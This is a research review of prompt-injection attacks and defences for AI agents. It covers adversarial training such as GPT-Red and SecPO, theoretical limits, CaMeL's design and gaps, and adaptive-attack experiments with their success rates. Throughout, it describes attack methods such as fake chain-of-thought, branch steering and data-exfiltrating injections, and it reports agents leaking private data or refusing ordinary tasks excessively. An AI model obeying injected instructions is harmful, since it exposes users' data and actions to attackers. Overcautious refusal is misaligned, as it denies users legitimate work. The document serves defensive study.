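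The lowest rate for GPT-Red's own attacks, 0.05%, is for direct injections, so it does not apply to the inbox attack. Sol's rate for indirect injections is about 75 times as high.

Success rates also differ between attacks. In a fake chain-of-thought attack, the attacker's text imitates the private reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and the model mistakes that text for its own reasoning. An early version of GPT-Red discovered this class of attack. Wallace and colleagues report that training against it reduced the success rate to about 4%, which is still some 80 times the average for direct injections.

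In a harder test, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for evaluation. It also withheld some sets of tasks, including all agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 became more resistant to attacks in all the withheld sets during training, so it had learned more than how to resist the particular attacks it had seen. However, its success rate in resisting the withheld attacks ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Wallace and colleagues note that grading errors and ambiguous cases can keep any model from reaching 100%.

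OpenAI checked whether GPT-5.6 had become more resistant to injected instructions only because it did less. It reported no loss of ordinary capabilities and concluded that the model was not refusing legitimate requests by default, but its announcement gives no figures for wrongful refusals.

### How far the resistance carries over

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 mainly against GPT-Red, the attacker that had supplied its training examples. GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios, but it had trained against models up to GPT-5.5. The published results do not include a version of GPT-Red retrained against GPT-5.6.

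An experiment with GPT-5-Mini-R suggests that retraining the defender could make a considerable difference. Guo and colleagues stopped updating the trained defender and used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against it. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate gradually climbed during training. When the researchers added a second model to check the defender's responses, the attacker improved much more slowly.

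They also recruited 127 people to attack GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5-Mini-R, offering bounties for success and letting them refine their attacks as they went. Participants succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model, an average of 52 compared with 33. Adding the second model as a monitor reduced the rate to 7.1%. The training therefore gave protection against people as well as against the automated attacker. However, the tasks involved simple rules such as keeping a PIN secret, so the percentages do not apply directly to agents that read email.

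OpenAI continued this training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in OpenAI's own GPT-Red tests, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks' success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about one-eighteenth of the earlier rate.

Astra improved less on attacks from another source. Gray Swan tested both models on 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions, and estimated the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. This was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, a reduction to about a third. OpenAI's own figure is a rate per attempt. For comparison, if every attempt in Gray Swan's test independently had the same chance *p* of success, then

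1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁵ = 0.085,

which gives a *p* of about 0.6%. That is nearly three times the 0.21% in OpenAI's own test. The calculation is only approximate, since some scenarios are easier to attack than others, and the two tests also use different tasks. But it suggests that Astra's resistance to GPT-Red carries over only partly to attacks that other people have written.

Training on a few levels of authority also may not prepare a model for the more complicated rankings that agents often face when they read from many sources. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tested 13 leading models on conflicts between instructions at many levels. GPT-5.4 scored 39.4% and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 42.7%, although the researchers estimated that at least about 80% was achievable. OpenAI had reported over 99% for the earlier GPT-5 on tests with two levels, but those tests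 used different tasks, so the extra levels may not account for the whole difference.

Training also depends on which scenarios the developers build. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red less practice with images and with attacks spread over several conversation turns, and plan to cover these more fully. For indirect injections, they assume that the attacker controls a single tool response or a limited set of files without special privileges. This assumption covers a malicious email or web page but not attackers with wider access.

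## Theoretical reasons why a trained defence gives no guarantee

Training on more scenarios can lower the attack success rate further, as GPT-6 Astra's results suggest. A guarantee would require a reason why no injected text, including text nobody has tried yet, can make the agent act against its user. The argument that training cannot provide such a reason starts with how a language model reads its input.

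### One channel for instructions and data

A parameterised query protects a database because ordinary code enforces the boundary between command and data, so a programmer can check that it holds for every possible input.

Language models have no such boundary, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and written by David C, one of its technical directors. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, using the same kind of calculation for the developer's instructions as for a stranger's email. Detecting injections, marking text as data and training models to favour real instructions are all attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks.

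David C considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection because the comparison leads developers to expect a similar fix. David C instead compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that has special privileges and can be tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of looking for a cure.

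A shared channel does not by itself rule out protection. Ordinary computers keep programs and data in the same memory, but engineers have added hardware that tags each region of memory with its purpose and enforces the difference. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), which makes the same comparison, offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models that convert instructions and data into the same kind of numerical representation, but only if nothing enforces a separation between them. Today's agents have no such enforcement, because only the model's training determines what effect a label has.

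### How models represent who is speaking

That effect may be weak. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured it with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They put each passage of ordinary web text under five labels in turn (system, user, the model's private reasoning, its answer, and tool output) and trained the probes to identify the label. Because the passages were the same under every label, the probes could learn only what the label itself changed inside the model.

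The researchers next took 200 real conversations and labelled the users' words as tool output, as happens when an email contains a command written in a user's style. If the models relied on the label, the probes should have identified the text as tool output. Instead, in four openly available models, the probes gave the user role an average probability of 76% to 88% and tool output never more than 20%, so the style of the text mattered more than its label.

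The probe readings also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, Ye and colleagues measured how strongly the model represented the injected command as the user's before it wrote any response. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest readings and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. Ye and colleagues concluded that models resist injections mainly by recognising familiar attacks and do not reliably track who wrote the text. This would help explain why resistance carries over only partly to attacks from other sources.

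Their evidence for this explanation has limits. They probed four fairly small models and have not yet shown whether the largest commercial models behave the same way. A model can also misjudge who is speaking and still refuse the injected instruction. In another of their experiments, most models obeyed ordinary injections in at most 2% of attempts.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted the probes to detect attacks in two other models by measuring how closely untrusted text resembled a system message. The detectors scored between 0.63 and 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The work was exploratory and did not test tool results, but the scores suggest that the models' internal activity can help detect attacks but does not cleanly separate them from harmless text.

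### Agents have to act on what they read

Even a model that always identified the source of its text correctly could still be attacked, because users sometimes delegate authority to a tool result, as in OpenAI's example of the company wiki. If an engineer tells a coding agent to follow the instructions in a support ticket, and an attacker can edit that ticket, the attacker's text will have the same label as the real author's, so no rule based only on the text's location can distinguish them.

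*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) states that if a model is to act on data, that data must influence its output. An attacker may not need to write an instruction, because hostile data can do harm through the arguments of a tool call, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes. For example, an agent that ignores every command in an invoice may still copy a false account number from it into a payment.

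A rule can consider more than where an instruction appears. For example, a user who tells the agent to follow one ticket has not told it to follow the others, and an agent repairing a login page has no reason to export a list of customers. Checks like these rule out many attacks. But when the attacker asks for something the ticket might plausibly have contained, the agent has to judge the request on its merits, and it could get this wrong, as a human assistant could.

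Developers can reduce the damage from a wrong judgement by restricting what the agent can do. David C recommends a principle from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An agent reading email from strangers could then not use privileged tools, even for a legitimate request.

### Average cases and worst cases

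Training lowers the average success rate of attacks similar to those the developer has sampled, but an attacker looks for the ones that still work. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* argues that when a model learns a probabilistic separation between instructions and data, attackers can use an optimiser, a program that automatically searches for inputs that break that separation.

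Automated attackers such as GPT-Red bring this kind of search into training, but they can also miss attacks. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a result about adversarial prompts in general. They gave each sentence a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and described a model as a mixture of two parts. The badly behaved part, *P*₋, has weight α, and the well-behaved part, *P*₊, has weight 1 − α. Training can make α very small, but a prompt changes the balance. After the model reads a prompt *s*, the odds in favour of the badly behaved part are

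α / (1 − α) × *P*₋(*s*) / *P*₊(*s*).

Text that is much more likely to come from *P*₋ than from *P*₊ therefore raises the odds, however small α was at the start. Wolf and colleagues assume that each further sentence drawn from *P*₋ adds more than β, on average, to the logarithm of the ratio *P*₋(*s*) / *P*₊(*s*). They also assume that the average score of *P*₋ never rises above some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. They proved that some prompt with a length of

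(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences then brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, where ε can be as small as one likes.

Because the formula uses a logarithm, making the badly behaved part a thousand times less likely adds only log(1000)/β, or about 6.9/β, sentences to the prompt. From experiments on Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated that β lay between 5 and 20, so this would add at most about one and a half sentences. A fixed introductory prompt that encourages good behaviour also fails to prevent the attack, though the length at which the attack is guaranteed to work then grows in proportion to the length of that introduction.

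The theorem does not apply if training removes the bad behaviour completely, so that α is zero, or if the two parts become too similar to tell apart as the prompt gets longer. It shows that a successful prompt exists, but attackers have no direct access to *P*₋, which they could use to find one. In their experiments, Wolf and colleagues used a specially trained model as a substitute for *P*₋.

The theorem also fits prompt injection imperfectly. It gives each sentence a fixed score, but forwarding an email is good behaviour when the user asks for it and bad behaviour when a stranger does. It also does not treat labelled tool results separately. Developers still cannot easily avoid its conclusion by reducing α to zero, because an agent must remain able to forward email and, for tasks like the support ticket, willing to follow instructions in tool results.

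*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) gives a different proof, for wrappers that alter a prompt before the model receives it. It shows that no wrapper can change similar prompts in similar ways, leave safe prompts alone and make every unsafe prompt safe all at once. A wrapper that leaves safe prompts alone must do so even when they are very close to the threshold of being unsafe. If it also treats similar prompts similarly, it must leave a prompt at the threshold unchanged too. If the danger rises steeply enough beyond that point, some unsafe prompts remain unsafe after passing through the wrapper. The proof does not cover hard blocklists, yes-or-no classifiers, filters on the model's output or human review. It also has little bearing on refusal training, which changes the model and leaves the prompt alone.

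None of these results sets a minimum success rate in practice. A successful prompt may exist but be so rare that attackers almost never find it. GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded far less often against Astra than against GPT-5.6 Sol, and the theorems described here do not rule out a further fall. The results do mean that a low measured success rate, even zero, does not prove that every attack will fail.

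### Whether a low rate could be enough

The three developers broadly accept this. OpenAI says that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved and that its nature makes deterministic security guarantees "challenging". *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) says that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it called prompt injection "far from a solved problem", which was a description of the situation at the time, not a prediction.

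David C comes closest to calling a solution impossible, writing that there is a good chance nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection the way parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. In June 2026 Ariel Fogel, a researcher at OWASP, still called it an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

A defence can be useful without a guarantee. Companies give employees access to email and bank accounts although some will fall for scams, and they manage the risk with spending limits and second signatures. OpenAI considers prompt injection a similar problem, and its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up information or access. OpenAI wants users to be able to trust its browser agent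 as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". Anthropic's stated aim, also short of perfection, is agents that can handle high-value tasks "without significant prompt injection risk".

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* called OpenAI's comparison with scams misleading. Employees vary in what deceives them, whereas a message that deceives one agent is likely to deceive many others running on the same model. However, a developer who discovers the attack can retrain the model and protect all those agents at once, which no employer can do with its staff.

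Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on what the agent can do. An attack success rate that is tolerable for an agent that suggests restaurants may be far too high for one that pays invoices. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security, interviewed in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), doubted that browser agents were yet worth the risk for everyday users. David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

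### CaMeL, a design that limits what an injection can do

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), a system that assumes an injection may fool a model and uses ordinary software to restrict what happens next. It builds on Willison's 2023 design, which divides the work between a privileged model that plans the task without seeing untrusted text and a quarantined model that reads the untrusted text but cannot call tools.

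*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains CaMeL using the example of a user who asks the agent to find Bob's address in their last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder.
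2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email and stores it in a variable. The privileged model never reads the contents.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns a value, which must have the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter records that this address came from an untrusted email. Before sending the reminder, it checks a security policy, which may allow the address, block it or ask the user.

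In Willison's original design, an injection in the email could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the program would send the message there. CaMeL addresses this weakness by recording where each value came from and applying a policy check.

If the user asks only for a summary of their inbox, the program contains no call to the email tool. A malicious email can distort the summary but cannot make the agent forward anything, however persuasive it is. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, meaning that only the user's request and other trusted information determine which sequences of tool calls are possible. Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's creators, co-wrote the paper.

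This guarantee comes from CaMeL's design, and nobody has proved that its software implements all of that design correctly. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out that CaMeL has no theorem comparable to those for some other systems, and that its creators called a formal treatment a "crucial direction" for further work. They also found ways private information could escape the interpreter's tracking. They built an alternative and proved its central security properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

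### What CaMeL leaves uncovered

CaMeL prevents an attacker from adding steps to the plan, but the attacker may still influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The privileged model writes a plan with many branches in advance, and another model looks at the screen to decide which branch to follow. In an attack the paper calls branch steering, a fake button can lead the agent down a dangerous branch that was already in the plan.

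Attacks remain difficult to stop when the user asks the agent to follow instructions in a file. Garby and colleagues tested their own system on banking tasks, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The CaMeL paper places the same case outside the attacks its system is meant to stop. Tracking the source of the payment details can block the payment, but it cannot show whether the file's contents are genuine.

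In another test, Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without its security policies and asked it to follow a file's instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named. The plan was technically the user's, but it gave whoever wrote the file control over the tools.

In *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, list other gaps. CaMeL trusts everything the user enters, including text pasted from elsewhere, and does not check its final output. A summary could therefore pass on an attacker's instruction for the user to carry out.

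The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together, even if CaMeL protects each one. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. The coordinating agent included a summary of the database in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request, including an injected instruction from the database, as coming from its user, so it sent the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by having the agents pass instructions and untrusted data separately, with an interpreter to enforce the separation.

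The researchers tested the fix on 949 attacked tasks with each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the fix. GPT-5.5 also resisted every attack without CaMeL, but the researchers estimate that the true success rate of similar attacks against it could be as high as 0.4%, and they warn that stronger adaptive attacks might succeed. If the interpreter works as intended, control-flow integrity does not depend on which attacks they tested.

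### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL agents finish fewer tasks, partly because the privileged model has to plan without seeing what the tools return. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this effect on a set of industrial tasks with every security policy turned off. CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. More capable models seem to plan ahead better, so this part of the loss may continue to shrink.

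Security policies also reduce the number of tasks completed, and better planning may not fix this. When Garby and colleagues turned the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 runs of the banking tasks, about half as many as without them. Some tasks require an action that a strict policy forbids, such as paying an account whose number appears in a file.

*SecureClaw* (2026) compared the system it introduces, also called SecureClaw, with CaMeL and Progent on AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents under attack. Of 629 attacks, none succeeded against CaMeL, four succeeded against SecureClaw and 24 against Progent. However, CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the other two completed 59 each. The test used an adapted version of CaMeL, which may have affected its score. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of tasks in its original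 evaluation.

Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. When a policy doesn't settle whether an action is allowed, the system asks the user, and Willison warns that people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading. Reducing the number of requests requires either broader permissions or an agent with a narrower job. Willison (2025), *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations that recommends giving agents narrower jobs. Its designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks, but general-purpose browser agents are sold for that purpose.

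## Experiments in which the attacker adapts to the defence

The theoretical results suggest that some attack will get past a trained model, but they don't show how hard that attack is to find. Researchers measure that difficulty by first replaying known attacks against a defence, then letting an attacker revise them with the defence in place.

### Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini 2.0

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested defences against attackers who adapt to them. In their scenarios, a conversation with Gemini already contains a private detail, such as the user's passport number. The user then asks for a summary of an email or calendar invitation in which the attacker has placed an instruction. The attack succeeds only if Gemini makes a valid tool call that passes the detail to the attacker.

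The attacker did not know the detail or the earlier conversation, so the researchers created 2,000 artificial conversations for each scenario, let the attacker practise on some, and tested the resulting texts on others. The success rate is the share of test conversations in which the attacker's single best text worked.

The researchers used three automated attackers. Two wrote injections in ordinary language, and the third added apparently random tokens. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash without defences, at least one of the three had a success rate above 70% in every scenario, and a highly successful injection cost less than $10 to produce.

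Shi and colleagues then tested eight defences, one at a time, in a scenario with a calendar invitation and a passport number. The known attacks were texts developed against Gemini with no defence. For the revised attacks, the researchers ran the attackers again with each defence in place. The table gives the highest success rate that any of the three attackers reached.

| Defence | Known attacks | Revised attacks |
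|---|---|---|
| Examples of injections, placed before the invitation | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Rewording of the invitation by another model | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Filter for improbable strings of text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Gemini's own check for an attack | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Classifier that reads the invitation and Gemini's response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Warning not to disclose private data, placed after the invitation | 5.8% | 10.8% |
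| Classifier that reads the user's request and Gemini's response | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Spotlighting seems to lose little in this table because one attacker already had a 75.2% success rate without adapting. Adapting raised the other two attackers' success rates from 18.0% to 82.4% and from 13.0% to 64.8%. A developer who had tested spotlighting only against known texts from those two would have thought it fairly effective.

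Revising the attacks lowered their highest success rate against the filter for improbable text and the classifier that reads the invitation. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give the attacker poor feedback for improving a text, although the model remains vulnerable. For the classifier, the rate fell from 68.2% to 14.8%, but the higher figure is a better guide to its weakness because an attacker could still use the older text.

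The last two defences in the table worked well. The classifier's input includes the user's request but not the invitation, so the attacker can influence it only through Gemini's response. However, Shi and colleagues think both defences are probably suited to this simple test, in which the attacker needs only one extra tool call, and might do worse against longer attacks. The warning would also hinder a user who wanted Gemini to give their passport number to an airline.

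### Retraining Gemini on the attacks

Google used the same attackers to produce training data for Gemini 2.5. The researchers collected thousands of injections that had worked. To get a correct response to each, they ran the model with the warning in place and kept the responses in which the attack failed. The classifier that reads the user's request then removed any remaining bad responses. The researchers fine-tuned the model to respond this way without the warning, and added reinforcement learning. They trained it on the email tool but not the calendar tool, to test whether the resistance carried over to a tool it hadn't been trained on.

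The success rate fell from 92% to 18% on a set of 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed for Gemini 2.0. Shi and colleagues write that if they had stopped there, they would have overestimated the new model's robustness. They then ran the three attackers directly against Gemini 2.5.

| Attacker | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
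| Ordinary language, seeing only Gemini's output | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Ordinary language, also seeing probabilities | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Random tokens, also seeing probabilities | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average reduction was about 47 percentage points. Training stopped nearly all the attacks that used random tokens, but the attacker with the least access still succeeded 94.6% of the time with the calendar tool. Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 cut that rate to 6.2%. Since the warning had already limited the same attacker to a 10.8% success rate on Gemini 2.0, most of the protection in this scenario came from the warning.

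Training did not noticeably harm Gemini's general abilities, and the new model matched other leading models on a public leaderboard. But Shi and colleagues trained and tested it with the same three attack methods, so they could not say how well it was protected against other methods.

They also found that more capable models are not automatically more secure. Gemini had become much more capable since early 2024 without a similar gain in resistance to injections, and models that followed instructions better were sometimes easier to attack. They suspect this is partly why Gemini 2.5 improved less against attacks in ordinary language. OpenAI's later gains with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra do not contradict the finding, because OpenAI trained those models specifically against injections.

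### Twelve published defences

Five months later, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations applied the same kind of test to twelve of other people's defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. The original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero for most of them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the researchers got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

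Three of the twelve defences relied on wording in the prompt, three on training and four on filters. The other two used a secret check. One of these, MELON, runs the agent a second time without the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool call again, MELON flags the call as coming from an injection.

For most of the tests on agents, the researchers used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo and an automated attacker that could make up to 800 attempts at each. They report scenario-level rates, which are not comparable with the rates for Gemini above. The table shows the results when they added seven of the defences to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of attempts is the median for the scenarios in which the attacker succeeded.

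| Defence | Known attack | Revised attacks | Attempts needed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor (Google's filter) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
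| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

With spotlighting, the attacker needed one extra attempt. PIGuard was the most resistant defence, but with it in place the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

The trained defences did no better. StruQ failed in every case the researchers tested, even though its software prevents an attacker from forging the separators. In most of the attempts, the attacker imitated a system message in ordinary words, which only the model's training could have stopped. Meta-SecAlign, a later system by some of StruQ's creators, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the automated attacker raised it to 96%.

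OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini resisted the attacks better than the other models. The known attack never worked on it, with or without a defence. Revised attacks succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence and in 47% with spotlighting, so spotlighting may have helped here. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would have raised both rates.

The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants were not told which defence, if any, they faced, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the automated attacker tried, while the automated attacker succeeded in 69% of them. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

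However, most individual attempts failed. In one task, 11.1% of the attacks people submitted against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning enabled succeeded, compared with only 0.4% when MELON protected it.

### How much the attackers' advantages matter

Like Anthropic's adaptive tests, these experiments favour the attacker. Nasr and colleagues knew the user's task, could try hundreds of attack texts and assumed plenty of computing power. They chose these conditions to find out whether each defence could fail, not how hard it was to break.

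Success rates from experiments in which the attacker adapts to the defence do not predict how often attacks succeed in practice, but they show that a weakness exists and that someone can find it with a given amount of effort.

The attacks often took little effort, though. Half of the successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro with spotlighting needed no more than 14 attempts. An attacker can also make these attempts on their own copy of an agent and send the victim only the finished text, much as GPT-Red practised on a simulation before attacking the real vending-machine agent.

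Practising on a different model is less useful to an attacker than practising on the target model. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) cites a large competition whose results showed significant barriers to transferring attacks between open-source and frontier models. Someone who wants to attack a commercial agent may therefore need access to the model it uses, which they can often buy.

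*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an attacker with much less access. The attacker had no information about which defence was in use or what the user had asked for. Its only feedback was how many times each injected text had worked, and it had six rounds to improve the texts.

Even with limited access, the adapted attack weakened several filters. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% for the known attack to 28.0%, and against another filter, DataFilter, from 12.6% to 33.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more resistant model, the rate against PIGuard rose only to 4.6%. Limiting the attacker's access helped, but it did not restore the near-zero rates that the fixed test had suggested for GPT-4o-mini.

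The success rate also depended on how much the user's request specified. Ma and colleagues divided the tasks into three groups: tasks where the user specifies everything, tasks where the agent must look up a detail such as an amount, and tasks where the user lets a document decide the action. Against GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, revised attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time in the first group and 54.2% in the third. In the third group, an attacker can make the injection look like ordinary data, and a filter that looks for instructions may miss it.

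Defences that restrict the agent's actions were more effective. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of the five models. Progent, which checks each tool call against a policy, let through 7.7% of the revised attacks on GPT-4o-mini and lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by at most 7 percentage points.

Progent has its own weak point, the language model that writes and updates its policies. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Progent's developers attacked that model themselves and reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%.

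### Trained defences that held up better

Two research groups have since trained models that resisted adaptive attackers much better than StruQ or Meta-SecAlign. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, argue that earlier defences failed because they looked for text that resembled an injection, which an attacker can always reword. Because the user's request stays the same however the attacker words the injection, their method, RETA, trains the model to reason after each tool result about whether its next action follows from that request.

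An attacker rewarded only for success tends to repeat one trick. To make the training attacks more varied, RETA also gives its attacker an extra reward for strategies that its earlier attacks do not explain. Six kinds of adaptive attack each succeeded less than 10% of the time against RETA, with average success rates of 2.92% and 3.75% on two small models.

These results are less impressive than they look. The adaptive tests used only 40 scenarios for each model, so a single successful attack adds 2.5 percentage points to the success rate. The attackers were also fairly weak, with average success rates of about 32% and 14% against the same models without a defence. On the first model, Meta-SecAlign held their success rate to 12.5%, but Nasr and colleagues had broken a larger version in 96% of scenarios.

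*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger test, running the attack from *The Attacker Moves Second* on the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios, again with up to 800 attempts. The attack succeeded in 81.3% of scenarios against the open model Qwen3.6-27B, in 78.8% after the model was trained with Meta-SecAlign's method, and in 8.8% (seven of 80) after it was trained with SecPO. This last rate is about the same as the rate against GPT-5.5, a far larger model with additional safeguards.

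SecPO changes two parts of Meta-SecAlign's training, starting with the attacks. Nasr and colleagues had noted that in image recognition, training gave real robustness only when researchers optimised new attacks against the model as it learned. Chen and colleagues did this for prompt injection. For each training example, another model proposed eight injections in each of 30 rounds, and the defended model trained on the best of the 240. OpenAI's GPT-Red also supplies new attacks during training, but SecPO uses much less compute because it does not train the attacker. Chen and colleagues ran this search while training a small Llama model, then reused the resulting attacks to train Qwen.

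The second change is to what the model learns from each attack. Both methods use a good response, *g*, which carries out the user's task, and a bad response, *b*, which follows the injection. Let *P* be the model in training, *R* the original model and *x* the input with the injection. Training increases the margin

*m* = β × [log(*P*(*g* | *x*) / *R*(*g* | *x*′)) − log(*P*(*b* | *x*) / *R*(*b* | *x*′))],

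where β is a positive constant. In Meta-SecAlign, *x*′ is the same input as *x*, with the injection. The original model often prefers the bad response to that input, so the new model can reach a high margin just by preferring it somewhat less. In SecPO, *x*′ is the input without the injection. The original model then has no reason to prefer the bad response, so the new model has to resist the injection more strongly to reach the same margin. The smaller the margin, the more an example changes the model, so SecPO concentrates on the injections that most misled the original.

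Both changes lowered the attack success rate. In a test on following instructions, the rate against Qwen was 93.7% with Meta-SecAlign's method, 60.9% with the stronger attacks added, and 13.3% with the new margin as well. The model completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. In the AgentDojo scenarios where the attacker succeeded, the median cost of an attack rose from $2.56 against the original model to $13.20.

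Most of the remaining successful attacks resembled social engineering, presenting the attacker's action as a necessary part of the user's task. In 75 of a separate set of 140 successful attacks, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

Chen and colleagues do not think that their own method, SecPO, or recent commercial models have solved prompt injection. They found that Claude Opus 5.0 completed 70.0% of ordinary tasks in AgentDyn, a test that requires agents to change their plans according to what they read, while GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. They attribute much of the difference to excessive refusals. SecPO assumes that the developer has correctly labelled all untrusted text, and it trains the model to ignore every injected instruction in that text. However, an agent reading a company wiki or a support ticket must follow such instructions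 when they are consistent with the user's request, and only then. Chen and colleagues say that getting a model to do this remains an open problem.

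## Fixed attack sets and public competitions

An adaptive test has to start again for each new model, and its result depends on the attacker's skill. In another approach, Gray Swan, the company behind Shade, offers prizes to members of the public who attack many models at once, then replays the best attacks against later models. The competition is adaptive, but the replayed attacks are a fixed set.

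### How the competition worked

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. The UK government's AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it. Anthropic proposed the competition and helped design the scenarios, along with OpenAI, Amazon and Meta. Participants did not know which company's model they were attacking, because the website gave each model a random name.

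The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools such as an online shop or a home automation system, agents that write code, and agents that operate a computer through its screen. Each scenario began partway through a task. The participant saw the conversation so far, knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take, and wrote text for one place an outsider might control, such as an email or a comment in a file. The agent then had a single turn, in which it could call several tools.

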